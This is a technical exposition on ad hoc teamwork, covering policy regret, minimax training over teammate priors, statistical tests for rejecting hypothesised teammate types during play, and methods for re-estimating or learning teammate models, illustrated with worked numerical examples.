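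In the earlier 20-round game with a teammate who helps only after Joint, always playing Safe earns 20 and always playing Joint earns 26.6. Yet both policies have zero external regret. A teammate who sees only Safe never helps, so Joint would have earned nothing against the teammate's same actions.

External regret can even be lower for the worse policy. Powers and Shoham give the example of a prisoner's dilemma against Tit-for-Tat. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4. Over 100 rounds, constant cooperation earns 300 but has an external regret of 100, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 400. Constant defection earns only 103 and has no regret.

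Arora and colleagues define policy regret, which takes the reactions into account:

$$R_{\text{pol}} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\big(a,\, b^t(a, \dots, a)\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a^t, b^t)$$

The first sum uses the actions the teammate would have taken if the learner had always played $a$. In the small game, always playing Safe now has a regret of 6.6 and always playing Joint has none.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low with every teammate. For example, a teammate might help from round two on if the learner opens with Joint, and never help otherwise. HBA with equal belief in the 0.9 and 0.2 types opens with Safe and earns 100 over 100 rounds, while constant Joint would have earned 138.6. Arora and colleagues prove that for any learner, there is some opponent whose reaction to the first move causes a loss proportional to the length of the game.

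A learner can keep its policy regret low against opponents with limited memory by repeating each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory and judging the action by its average payoff over the block. With the teammate who helps only after Joint, a ten-round block of Joint earns at least 12.6, compared with 10 for Safe, so the learner can discover that Joint is better. If an algorithm's external regret without blocks grows with the square root of $T$, its policy regret with blocks grows with $T^{2/3}$, so the average policy regret per round still shrinks towards zero.

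This result compares the learner only with constant actions. With the teammate who helps in odd rounds, the best constant action is Safe, so a learner can have no policy regret and still earn 0.2 less per round than the best response. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) widens the comparison to a class of policies that may depend on the history, but its definition still limits the opponent's memory to the learner's most recent policies.

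### Training against the worst prior

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, prepare the learner for the least favourable mix of training teammates. Their method treats training as a game in which the learner chooses a policy $\pi$ and an imaginary opponent chooses a prior $\beta$ over the training situations $\sigma$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\beta} \sum_{\sigma} \beta(\sigma)\, U(\pi, \sigma)$$

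$U(\pi, \sigma)$ is the learner's expected payoff in situation $\sigma$. Each situation combines some number of copies of the learner with teammates from the training population. The training algorithm alternates between improving the policy and shifting the prior towards situations where the learner's expected payoff is lowest. A learner that solves this game is guaranteed a minimum expected payoff with any mix of the training teammates.

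With the 0.9 and 0.2 types in the small game, the worst prior puts all its weight on the 0.2 type, so the learner always plays Safe and can count on 1 per round. If the types were 0.9 and 0.8, the learner would play Joint and could count on 1.12 per round, but only if the teammate helped at least 80 per cent of the time.

Villin and colleagues also train learners to minimise their worst-case regret, which is the shortfall from the best response to each teammate. This prevents the prior from concentrating on teammates with whom no policy could do well. In a single round of the small game with the 0.9 and 0.2 types, the worst prior for regret gives the 0.9 type a probability of 0.73, which makes Joint and Safe equally good. The learner then plays Joint 27 per cent of the time, and its expected regret is 0.19 with either type.

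For teammates outside the training set, the guarantee depends on how similar they are to those in it. Suppose each possible teammate has a counterpart in the training set, and in every state the absolute differences between their action probabilities sum to less than $\epsilon$. Then, by Villin and colleagues' lemma, the worst-case payoff over $T$ rounds falls by at most $\epsilon T^2/2$ times the largest absolute payoff per round. Their proof omits a term for the final round, and if payoffs can be positive or negative, the factor should be $T(T+1)/2$ instead of $T^2/2$. The lemma gives no stronger guarantee for the average payoff, because all the new teammates might resemble the worst one in training.

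The experiment used a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine training partners and 512 new partners within $\epsilon = 0.5$ of them. The learner trained for the worst-case payoff earned at least 3.00 in expectation with every partner in both sets. The lemma would have allowed that minimum to fall by 11.25, so it gave no useful guarantee here, since payoffs in this game are never negative. The learner achieved its minimum by mostly defecting, which guarantees 1 per round. It had trained almost entirely against a defector and had not learned what to do when its partner cooperated, and its worst-case regret was 9.00. The learner trained to minimise regret had a worst-case regret of 4.35 on the new partners.

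The second test used two kitchens from a version of Overcooked in which each delivered soup earns 20. The held-out teammates were trained by the same process as the training teammates, but with a different random seed.

| How the learner was trained | Training teammates: average | Training teammates: worst | Held-out teammates: average | Held-out teammates: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
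| Worst-case regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Equal weight on all situations | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| Only with copies of itself | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 |

Both worst-case methods did better than equal weighting on held-out teammates. Some of this advantage probably comes from more effective training, since both methods also had higher averages with the training teammates, even though equal weighting directly optimises that average. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing prior acts like a curriculum and helps the learner improve faster.

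The learner trained for the worst-case payoff still scored less than a third as much with its worst held-out teammate as with its worst training teammate. On a separate set of benchmark teammates, its lowest score was 224.9, almost the same as its lowest in training. A designer could not have known which result to expect without a measure of how close new teammates are to the training set.

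## Detecting during play that no type fits

A learner can become almost certain of a type that its teammate's actions contradict. Suppose the teammate in the small game with Safe and Joint has helped in 60 of 100 rounds, and the hypothesised types help with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the 0.9 type is 0.999. But a teammate of that type would help in about 90 rounds, with a standard deviation of 3, so the actual count is ten standard deviations below that.

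The posterior does not show that no type fits, because it only gives the probabilities of the hypothesised types relative to each other. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes the same problem in robots that learn from physical corrections. Even methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without testing whether any of them is. If a person pushes a robot away because it is too close to her, and none of its hypotheses involves distance from people, the robot learns something she did not intend.

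A designer can sometimes know in advance that a type will be missing, because an agent that models others' reasoning to a fixed depth cannot represent one that reasons a level deeper. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, gave such agents a detector that compares observed with expected behaviour. The agents could then notice that something was wrong without understanding what, and opponents that reasoned more deeply exploited them less in two repeated games.

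### The behavioural hypothesis test

Model criticism means checking whether a given model could have produced the data, as opposed to choosing between models, which is called model selection. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) develops a form of model criticism for agents whose behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far. The learner simulates actions that a teammate of the hypothesised type might have taken and checks whether the real actions look unusual by comparison.

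The comparison uses score functions, which measure how well a sequence of actions agrees with the type's predictions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three:

$$z_1 = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \frac{\pi(H^\tau,a^\tau,\theta)}{\max_a \pi(H^\tau,a,\theta)}$$

$$z_2 = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \Big[1 - \sum_a \pi(H^\tau,a,\theta)\,\big|\pi(H^\tau,a^\tau,\theta)-\pi(H^\tau,a,\theta)\big|\Big]$$

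$$z_3 = \sum_a \min\Big[\text{share of rounds with action } a,\;\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi(H^\tau,a,\theta)\Big]$$

Three scores can measure how well a hypothesised type fits the teammate's observed actions. The first divides the probability the type assigns to each observed action by the probability of the type's most likely action. The second compares the observed action's probability with the probabilities of all the actions. The third measures how closely the teammate's overall action frequencies match the type's average predictions.

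After each round, the learner carries out these steps:

1. It adds the teammate's latest action to the observed sequence $\mathbf{a}$.
2. It draws an action from the type's probabilities for that round and adds it to a reference sequence $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$. It does the same for $N$ further simulated sequences $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$.
3. It compares each simulated sequence with the reference sequence using the test statistic below, where $\mathbf{a}^\tau$ stands for the first $\tau$ actions of a sequence and $w_k$ is the weight of score $k$:

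$$T(\tilde{\mathbf{a}},\hat{\mathbf{a}}) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sum_{k} w_k\big[z_k(\tilde{\mathbf{a}}^\tau)-z_k(\hat{\mathbf{a}}^\tau)\big]$$

4. It fits a skew-normal distribution to the $N$ resulting values.
5. It computes $T(\mathbf{a},\hat{\mathbf{a}})$ for the real actions and rejects the type if this value is too far out in the fitted distribution.

The skew-normal distribution is a bell curve that can lean to one side:

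$$f(x) = \frac{2}{\omega}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x-\xi}{\omega}\right)\Phi\!\left(\beta\,\frac{x-\xi}{\omega}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $\xi$ sets the location, $\omega$ the width and $\beta$ the skew. When $\beta = 0$, the formula gives an ordinary normal distribution. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show that the statistic's fluctuations eventually become normally distributed, but early in a game they can be heavily skewed.

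The rejection rule compares the height of the curve at the observed value with its height at the peak $\mu$:

$$p \approx \frac{f\big(T(\mathbf{a},\hat{\mathbf{a}})\big)}{f(\mu)}$$

The learner rejects the type if $p$ is below a chosen level, which was 0.01 in most of the experiments. A score can be suspiciously high as well as low. For example, a teammate who helps in every one of hundreds of rounds fits the 0.9 type too well.

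The same procedure can test the whole set at once. HBA plans with a mixture of its types, and the learner can treat this mixture as a single type $\hat\theta$:

$$\pi(H,a,\hat\theta) = \sum_{\theta\in\Theta^*}\Pr(\theta\mid H)\,\pi(H,a,\theta)$$

After one round of help in the small game, the mixture predicts help with probability 0.773. Rejecting the mixture means that the predictions behind the learner's current plan are wrong. This can happen even when the true type is in the set, if the learner has not yet identified it, so testing each type individually is also worthwhile.

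### A five-step example

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy illustrate the problem with a teammate who has three actions. The table adds the first score to their example.

| Step | Teammate's action | Hypothesised probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | Observed ratio | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
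| 4 | 3 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average | | | 0.47 | 0.81 |

In step 1, the teammate took an action that has probability 0.1 under the hypothesised type, whose most likely action has probability 0.6, so the ratio is 0.17. If the hypothesis were true, the ratio would be 1 with probability 0.6, 0.5 with probability 0.3 and 0.17 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.77.

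The learner can't rule out the hypothesis directly, because every observed action had a positive probability. Counting how often the teammate took each action doesn't help much either, since the predictions change at every step. But the score of 0.47 is well below the expected 0.81. With the probabilities in the table, a score this low would occur only 0.3 per cent of the time.

Each score misses some mismatches. Suppose a type helps with probability 0.9 in odd rounds and 0.1 in even rounds, while the teammate does the reverse. Both help half the time, so the third score indicates a near-perfect match, but the first score averages 0.20 instead of the 0.91 expected if the type were true. Conversely, suppose a type gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the teammate takes each of the first two half the time. The first score averages 0.75, just as it would if the type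 were true, but the third score is 0.75 instead of nearly 1.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore combine several imperfect scores. They want each score to be consistent, meaning that the true type maximises the score's expected value. The first score is not always consistent, although they describe it as consistent in general, because a type that gives every action the same probability scores 1 whatever the teammate does. A learner that used only this score could never reject such a type. The second score has the same defect, so a learner with such a type in its set needs the third.

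### What the experiments found

The first experiments used random behaviours, which draw new action probabilities for every round and ignore what the other player does. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, with 2, 10 or 20 actions per player. The hypothesised behaviour matched the true one in half of the interactions and was a different random behaviour in the other half. They measured accuracy as the percentage of rounds in which the test made the right decision.

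Accuracy was often close to 100 per cent and generally did not fall when there were more actions. The exceptions involved the third score, which rarely detected wrong hypotheses when used alone, because all random behaviours use their actions about equally often over a long game. Adding either of the other scores solved this, but the second and third together needed much more evidence when there were many actions.

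Raising the number of simulated sequences from 10 to 50 improved accuracy by up to 10 per cent, and raising it further to 100 added almost nothing. With 20 actions, 100 sequences and all three scores, each update of the test took less than 10 milliseconds on average, even when it included fitting the curve.

These figures are of little use for judging performance in short games. A test that takes 100 rounds to detect a wrong type is still 99 per cent accurate over 10,000 rounds, but many ad hoc teams will have finished their task by then. The experiment also did not include near misses, such as a 0.8 teammate and a 0.9 type, because two independently drawn random behaviours differ a great deal.

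The second set of experiments used the 78 two-action games and the three kinds of generated type from the study of priors: leader-follower-trigger agents, decision trees and neural networks. For each kind, each game had ten interactions of 10,000 rounds. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses, but its results with incorrect ones were mixed, whichever scores it used.

The test can miss a wrong type because it is passive, using only the evidence that the learner's own actions happen to produce. A decision tree's next action depends on what the learner did before, so a learner that keeps repeating a few patterns sees only a few branches. If the hypothesised tree differs from the true one only in the other branches, no test of the observed actions can distinguish them. In the experiments, accuracy improved significantly when the learner's side played randomly, especially for decision trees.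 It remained relatively low for neural networks, partly because some of the networks had almost identical action probabilities.

### Is the p-value really a p-value?

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, which is an area under the curve. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test approximates the p-value with a ratio of two heights of the curve, because the area under a skew-normal curve has no simple formula and it is unclear what "extreme" means when a curve is lopsided.

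The approximation makes the test more cautious but slower to detect a mismatch. A normal curve falls to 1 per cent of its peak height at 3.03 standard deviations from the mean, and only 0.24 per cent of its area lies further out. Every skew-normal density has a concave logarithm, so the region where its height is below a fraction $\alpha$ of the peak contains at most $\alpha$ of the area. If the fitted curve is right, a single check at the 1 per cent level therefore gives a false alarm at most 1 per cent of the time. An ordinary two-sided test at that level would reject at 2.58 standard deviations, and reaching 3.03 takes roughly 40 per cent more rounds.

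A learner can avoid fitting a curve by ranking the real score among the simulated ones. If $m$ of the $N$ simulated scores are at least as extreme as the real one, then $p = (m+1)/(N+1)$. With 50 simulations, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.02, so testing at the 1 per cent level takes at least 99 simulations. This $p$-value is exact only if the type's probabilities don't depend on earlier play, because the simulated sequences all reuse the real history.

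### Checking after every round

A more serious problem is that the learner runs the test repeatedly. With normally distributed data, an ordinary 5 per cent test repeated after each of 100 observations has about a 37 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If the learner continues forever, a false alarm is certain. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that methods designed for a fixed sample size lose their guarantees when the data determine when to stop.

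The accuracy figures above cannot show this problem because they are calculated per round, not per game. If the test wrongly rejected the true type in 1 per cent of rounds, its accuracy would be 99 per cent even if every game contained a false alarm. As a partial answer, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest combining p-values with other evidence and acting only when the rejection persists.

A likelihood-ratio test solves the problem directly. The learner chooses an alternative behaviour $q$ and multiplies together the ratios of the probabilities that $q$ and the tested type $\theta$ gave to each observed action:

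$$M_t = \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\frac{q(H^\tau,a^\tau)}{\pi(H^\tau,a^\tau,\theta)}$$

To test the 0.9 type against an alternative that helps with probability 0.6, the learner starts with $M = 1$. Each round of help multiplies $M$ by 0.6/0.9, or 0.667, and each round without help multiplies it by 0.4/0.1, or 4. If the 0.9 type is true, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so $M$ has no tendency to grow. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, compare such a process to the wealth of a player in a betting game. A player who bets against a true hypothesis at fair odds is unlikely ever to become rich. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

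$$P\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha$$

The learner can therefore check $M$ after every round and reject the type as soon as $M$ reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of ever rejecting a true type. According to *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020), the guarantee holds for any stopping rule that depends only on past data, and results from separate trials of the same hypothesis can be multiplied. So a learner that meets the same teammate again can continue from its previous value of $M$.

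If the teammate actually helps with probability 0.6, $\ln M$ grows by an average of 0.311 per round, the KL divergence between the 0.6 teammate and the 0.9 type. $\ln M$ has to reach ln 20, or 3.00, which suggests about 10 rounds. The exact average is nearer 12 because $M$ usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. A theorem in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) allows for the largest possible jump and gives an upper limit of 14.1 rounds for this average.

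The jumps also make the threshold stricter than necessary. In this example, the true probability of ever raising a false alarm is about 2.8 per cent instead of 5. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a lower threshold, and an even lower one if the tester fixes a maximum number of observations in advance.

### When the alternative is unknown

A learner whose types are all wrong seldom knows what to test them against. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, estimate the alternative during play. They study repeated games in which players agree to choose their actions with certain probabilities, and each player tests whether the others keep to the agreement. The alternative predicts each action from its past frequency:

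$$q(H^t,a) = \frac{n_t(a)+1}{t+|A|}$$

Here $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has taken action $a$ so far. The prediction for each round uses only earlier rounds, so if the tested type is true, the average factor is still 1 and Ville's inequality applies.

The table shows how this works in the small game when the teammate helps in exactly 60 per cent of rounds.

| Teammate's record | Belief in the 0.9 type | $M$ against the 0.9 type | $M$ against the 0.2 type |
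|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.67 | 8 | 17 |
| 9 of 15 | 0.74 | 32 | 93 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.80 | 134 | 550 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.999 | 4 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁵ |

The learner becomes more confident in the 0.9 type while the evidence against that type grows. By round 15, it can reject both types. Not knowing the alternative delays the rejection by a few rounds, since a test with the correct alternative of 0.6 would already have reached 22 after the first record.

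If the learner raises the alarm only after rejecting every type, it doesn't need a higher threshold for a larger set of types. When the true type is in the set, the learner can raise a false alarm only if it rejects that type, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time, however many other types there are.

Capitaine and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the average detection time, but it is very loose. For a teammate who differs from the tested type by 0.3, as here, the first term alone comes to 333 rounds at the 5 per cent level. The proof also assumes that the deviating player sticks to fixed action probabilities. Without a restriction like this, no test can be reliably sensitive to every possible deviation. For example, suppose the tested type helps half the time at random, while the teammate helps only in odd rounds. A test whose alternative uses only overall action frequencies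 would never detect the difference, but one whose alternative also uses the teammate's previous action would soon detect it.

Gauthier and colleagues handle unknown deviations by averaging $M$ over many alternatives. They tested this on a ten-by-ten grid, where a predator was supposed to move at random but sometimes chased its prey. The monitor had no information about how often the predator chased. Detection time grew with the inverse square of the deviation's size, as in their theory for a known alternative, so halving the deviation roughly quadrupled the detection time.

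A teammate that changes its behaviour during play is harder to detect. Suppose it helps with probability 0.9 for 100 rounds and 0.6 afterwards. With 0.6 as the alternative, $\ln M$ falls to about −22.6 by round 100, and the learner then needs another 82 rounds on average to reach the threshold. The behavioural hypothesis test has a similar weakness because its statistic averages over all prefixes of the action sequence. With the first two scores, the first of 100 actions counts about 500 times as much as the last.

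Capitaine and colleagues therefore propose a second test that divides play into blocks and compares the action frequencies in each block with the expected ones. Each comparison uses only the actions in that block, so earlier play that matched expectations cannot hide a later change. But each block adds another chance of a false alarm, and the test no longer limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole game.

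### Rejecting a type that gives the right action

All these tests check whether a type is true, but a false type can still lead the learner to the right action. For example, if a teammate helps 80 per cent of the time, a learner that relies on the 0.9 type correctly plays Joint. A likelihood-ratio test with the right alternative would still reject the type after about 70 rounds, and if the learner then switched to Safe, it would lose 0.12 per round.

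One solution is to test whether the chosen action is still the best one. Gauthier and colleagues do this to check whether players are in equilibrium. Let $X_t$ be the payoff the learner received in round $t$ minus what another action would have earned against the same teammate action, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. For a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the evidence that the other action is better is

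$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\lambda X_s)$$

In the small game, dividing payoffs by 1.4 gives $X = 0.4/1.4$ when the learner plays Joint and the teammate helps, and $X = -1/1.4$ when the teammate doesn't. If the teammate helps 80 per cent of the time, Joint is better on average, so $M$ has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. If the teammate helps 60 per cent of the time, Safe is better and $M$ tends to grow, fastest when $\lambda = 0.56$. A learner that doesn't know the best $\lambda$ can average $M$ over many values of $\lambda$.

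Even with the best $\lambda$, the learner needs about 100 rounds to detect that Joint is the wrong action, compared with about 12 to detect that the 0.9 type is false, because the true rate of 0.6 is much closer to 0.714, where the two actions are equally good, than to 0.9. By the time it detects that Joint is wrong, the learner has lost about 16 in total. A designer could use the faster test as an early warning and the slower one to decide whether the learner should change its action.

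The payoff test has the same limitation as external regret. If the teammate helps only after Joint and the learner always plays Safe, the payoff test does not flag Safe as a poor choice, and the likelihood-ratio test does not reject a type that never helps.

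## Revising the types or falling back during play

A learner that has rejected all its types still has to act in the next round. It can adjust a type, add a new one, discard old evidence or stop relying on types. The best option depends on what is wrong with the set of types and how much of the task is left.

### Re-estimating a parameter

The smallest repair keeps a type's structure and changes one of its parameters. In the game with Safe and Joint, the learner could replace its 0.9 and 0.2 types with one type that helps at an unknown rate $p$. If the teammate helped in 60 of 100 rounds, the learner would estimate $p$ at about 0.6, value Joint at 0.84 and play Safe.

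Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, give a general method for types with continuous parameters. The learner keeps one estimate $p^t$ of each type's parameters. After every action by the teammate, it selects one or more types, re-estimates their parameters, and updates its belief in all types using the current estimates:

$$\Pr(\theta \mid H^t) \propto \pi(H^{t-1}, a^{t-1}, \theta, p^t)\,\Pr(\theta \mid H^{t-1})$$

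They compared three estimators:

- **Gradient ascent** fits a polynomial to the probability of the latest action as a function of $p$, then moves the estimate uphill.
- **Bayesian updating** keeps a belief over parameter values, also as a polynomial. It multiplies this by the polynomial for the latest action and fits a new one of the original degree to the product.
- **Global optimisation** searches for the values that make the teammate's whole history most probable.

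Gradient ascent works badly in the small game because it uses only the latest action. The estimate rises by a fixed step of 0.05 after each round in which the teammate helps and falls by the same amount after each round in which it doesn't. If the teammate helps 60 per cent of the time, the estimate drifts towards 1, and the learner wrongly prefers Joint about 91 per cent of the time. Bayesian updating does better. With the degree-4 polynomials and five evenly spaced points that Albrecht and Stone used, it amounts to applying Bayes' rule at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and interpolating between them. The estimate eventually settles around 0.5, which is inaccurate but leads the learner to choose Safe. Global optimisation finds 0.6 if its search succeeds.

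To save time, the learner can update just one type per step. It can draw this type at random according to its beliefs, or use a bandit algorithm, which balances options that have paid off before against options it has rarely tried. The bandit's reward is how far the estimate moved, as a share of the possible range:

$$r^t = \frac{\sum_k |p_k^t - p_k^{t-1}|}{\sum_k (p_k^{\max} - p_k^{\min})}$$

Albrecht and Stone tested these methods in foraging, with four types that each had an unknown skill level, sight radius and viewing angle. With the correct parameters for the true type, the learner finished 98 per cent of tasks on a small grid and 79 per cent on a larger one. With random parameters, it finished 71 and 41 per cent. It often failed because it repeated the wrong actions forever, so a wrong parameter alone can make a set of types critical.

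Completion rates were lowest with gradient ascent, higher with Bayesian updating and highest with global optimisation. Updating one type per step worked about as well as updating all four, and choosing that type with the bandit algorithm worked better than drawing it from the beliefs in all but one comparison. The table shows the time for each update and the average final belief in the true type on the small grid.

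| Parameters | Seconds per update | Belief in the true type |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | none | 0.975 |
| Global optimisation, 10 points | 1 | 0.482 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.05 | 0.401 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.313 |
| Random | none | 0.314 |

With every estimator, the learner ended up over 90 per cent sure of some type on average. This may be partly because the belief update never corrects earlier likelihoods. If the true rate is 0.9 but the learner uses an estimate of 0.1 during five rounds of help, the true type's likelihood ends up $9^5$, or 59,049, times too small, and correcting the estimate later does not restore it.

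Re-estimation makes sense when a rejected type's errors are all in the same direction, for example when the teammate consistently helps 60 per cent of the time but the type predicts 90. If the parameters were already right, re-estimating them only adds noise, which can be harmful, judging by the gap between 0.975 and 0.482. The learner should test the revised type only on later actions, because a type will naturally fit the data used to estimate it. If the test rejects the type again, or the estimate keeps jumping or reaches the edge of its range, the type's structure is probably wrong.

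### Adding a model learned during play

If no parameter value fits, the learner can build a new type from the teammate's actions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy do this with conceptual types, which combine case-based reasoning (looking up similar past situations) with fictitious play (counting past actions). The designer supplies a distance $d$ between states and a radius $r$, and the model predicts action $a$ with probability

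$$\pi(H^t, a, \theta^c) = \eta \sum_{\tau < t:\, a^\tau = a} f(t-\tau)\, \max\!\left[0,\; 1 - \frac{d(s^t, s^\tau)}{r}\right]$$

Here $f$ can give recent rounds more weight, and $\eta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the learner has seen no similar state, the model assigns every action the same probability.

The small game has one state, so such a model just counts the rounds in which the teammate helps. Suppose it predicts help with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after the teammate has helped in $h$ of $n$ rounds, and starts with the same prior as the 0.9 and 0.2 types. The table shows the results when the teammate helps in exactly 60 per cent of rounds.

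| Teammate's record | Joint's value, two types | Choice | Belief in the learned model | Joint's value with it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.94 | Safe | 0.85 | 0.84 | Safe |
| 9 of 15 | 1.01 | Joint | 0.96 | 0.83 | Safe |
| 12 of 20 | 1.07 | Joint | 0.99 | 0.83 | Safe |
| 60 of 100 | 1.26 | Joint | over 0.999 | 0.84 | Safe |

The learner can include this model from the start instead of waiting for a test to reject the original types. If one of those types is true, the extra candidate raises the limit on total log-likelihood loss by only ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41. In the small game, the learner would still switch to Joint after one round of help.

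A larger task has many more states to learn about. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave HBA a conceptual type as its only type on an eight-by-eight foraging grid, HBA finished about 86 per cent of tasks with each of four distance measures. It was most efficient with a measure that treated two states as alike if the teammate stood in the same place and the same food remained. In their harder simulation, adding conceptual types to the four fixed behaviours brought no significant gain, because the fixed behaviours already resembled what the teammates had learned.

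Those models used only the nine most recent rounds, which lets them follow a changing teammate but makes their estimates noisy. In the small game, with a teammate who helps with probability 0.6, a plain nine-round count would give a help rate above 0.714 in 23 per cent of rounds, and the learner would wrongly play Joint each time.

### When a learned model frees a trapped learner

A learned model can restore the guarantee of finishing only if it can represent the teammate's behaviour. In the earlier matching task, the teammate alternates between L and R, and the learner's slightly noisy "R, L repeated" type is wrong in every round. Suppose the learner adds a model that counts the teammate's actions. The learner still never matches the teammate. Before each even round, the teammate has played L once more than R, so the learner plays L, but the teammate plays R. Before each odd round, the counts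 are equal, and the tiny remaining belief in the old type breaks the tie, so the learner plays R while the teammate plays L.

The learner therefore never finishes. If the model instead counts which action follows each of the teammate's actions, the learner matches its teammate in round four.

A learner may still act badly even if it predicts the next round correctly. In the doorway task, the teammate always waits for the learner to go first. After $n$ rounds of waiting, a counting model gives a probability of $1/(n+2)$ that the teammate will enter next, which approaches the true value of zero. But the model still implies that the teammate is certain to enter eventually, so a learner that doesn't discount future rewards waits forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner goes through after a few rounds.

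Albrecht and Stone explain that this can happen because a continuous belief over an unknown rate gives probability zero to any exact long-run frequency, which violates absolute continuity. Predictions of single actions can still converge even if predictions about the whole future do not.

Even with a correctly structured model, a learner may fail to discover how a teammate reacts to it. Suppose the teammate helps only after the learner plays Joint, but the learner keeps playing Safe. A model that conditions on the learner's previous action then has no data about what follows Joint. If the learner considers every rate of help after Joint equally likely, knowing the exact rate would raise its payoff by 0.057 per round on average, while one test would lower it by about 1. Testing therefore can't make up for that loss with fewer than 18 rounds left, and a learner that looks only ten rounds ahead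 will never test. The designer can spot this problem by checking whether the model has any observations for the actions the learner avoids.

### Borrowing from earlier teammates

A learner with few observations of its current teammates may have many of earlier ones. Barrett, Stone and colleagues, in *Teamwork with Limited Knowledge of Teammates*, introduced TwoStageTransfer to combine the two. In their main tests, the learner had watched the current team for 100 steps and each of 28 earlier teams for 50,000. The algorithm works as follows:

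1. For each earlier team, try ten weights for its data. At each weight, train decision trees on the weighted data and part of the new data, and measure their errors on the rest of the new data.
2. Keep the weight with the smallest error, and rank the earlier teams by this weight.
3. Go through the teams from the highest weight down. For each one, choose the weight again, this time including the data already added, and add the team's data at that weight.
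4. Train a final decision tree on the new data and everything added.
5. Add this tree to PLASTIC-Model's set of types.

With $|T|$ new observations, $|S|$ from an earlier team and $m$ weights to try, the weights are

$$w_i = \frac{|T|}{|T|+|S|}\left(1 - \frac{i}{m-1}\right), \qquad i = 0, \dots, m-1$$

The largest weight here is about 0.002. If every old observation gets this weight, an earlier team's 50,000 observations count about as much as the 100 new ones. The published pseudocode evidently contains two slips. It starts $i$ at 1, which makes the last weight negative, and it picks the weight with the largest error. Trying every combination of weights would take $10^{28}$ evaluations, while TwoStageTransfer needs only 560 but may miss the best combination.

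In the pursuit task, where four predators surround a prey, an agent using the new tree with the 28 old models caught significantly more prey than one using the old models alone. TwoStageTransfer also did better than three other transfer methods. One of these, TrBagg, performed poorly, apparently because it transferred the wrong information. The amount of new data mattered surprisingly little, with no significant difference between 10 and 100 observed steps, although 1,000 steps were better than 100.

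The learner in these tests watched its teammates before joining them, so those observations could not show how the teammates react to it. It did not change its models during play. To use the method during play, the learner would collect the first observations itself, train the tree and plan again. PLASTIC-Model can do this because it plans from models, while PLASTIC-Policy would have to learn a new policy.

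Transfer makes sense when every old model fails but the learner has records of teams with related behaviour. A needless transfer mainly wastes computing time, as long as the old models stay in the set. If the best weights are all close to zero, no earlier team resembles the current one, and the new tree is based on very little data. It is also a bad sign if the new tree predicts later actions worse than the old models do.

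Newer methods often rely on learned representations of teammates instead, as *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) notes. But a network that receives the relevant evidence may still not use it. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tested two kinds of transformer meant to improve from the record of earlier episodes without further training. Even when the transformers received the teammate's actions, their returns showed no real adaptation over successive episodes, across six task layouts and four families of scripted teammates.

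### Noticing a switch between known types

Sometimes the set of types is adequate but the teammate has changed from one type to another. Old evidence then slows the learner's response. Suppose a teammate in the small game helps in 90 of the first 100 rounds and then starts helping only 20 per cent of the time. By the time of the change, the log-odds of the 0.9 type have reached 114.6. They then fall by an average of 1.36 per round, so the learner keeps playing Joint for about 83 more rounds and loses about 60 in total.

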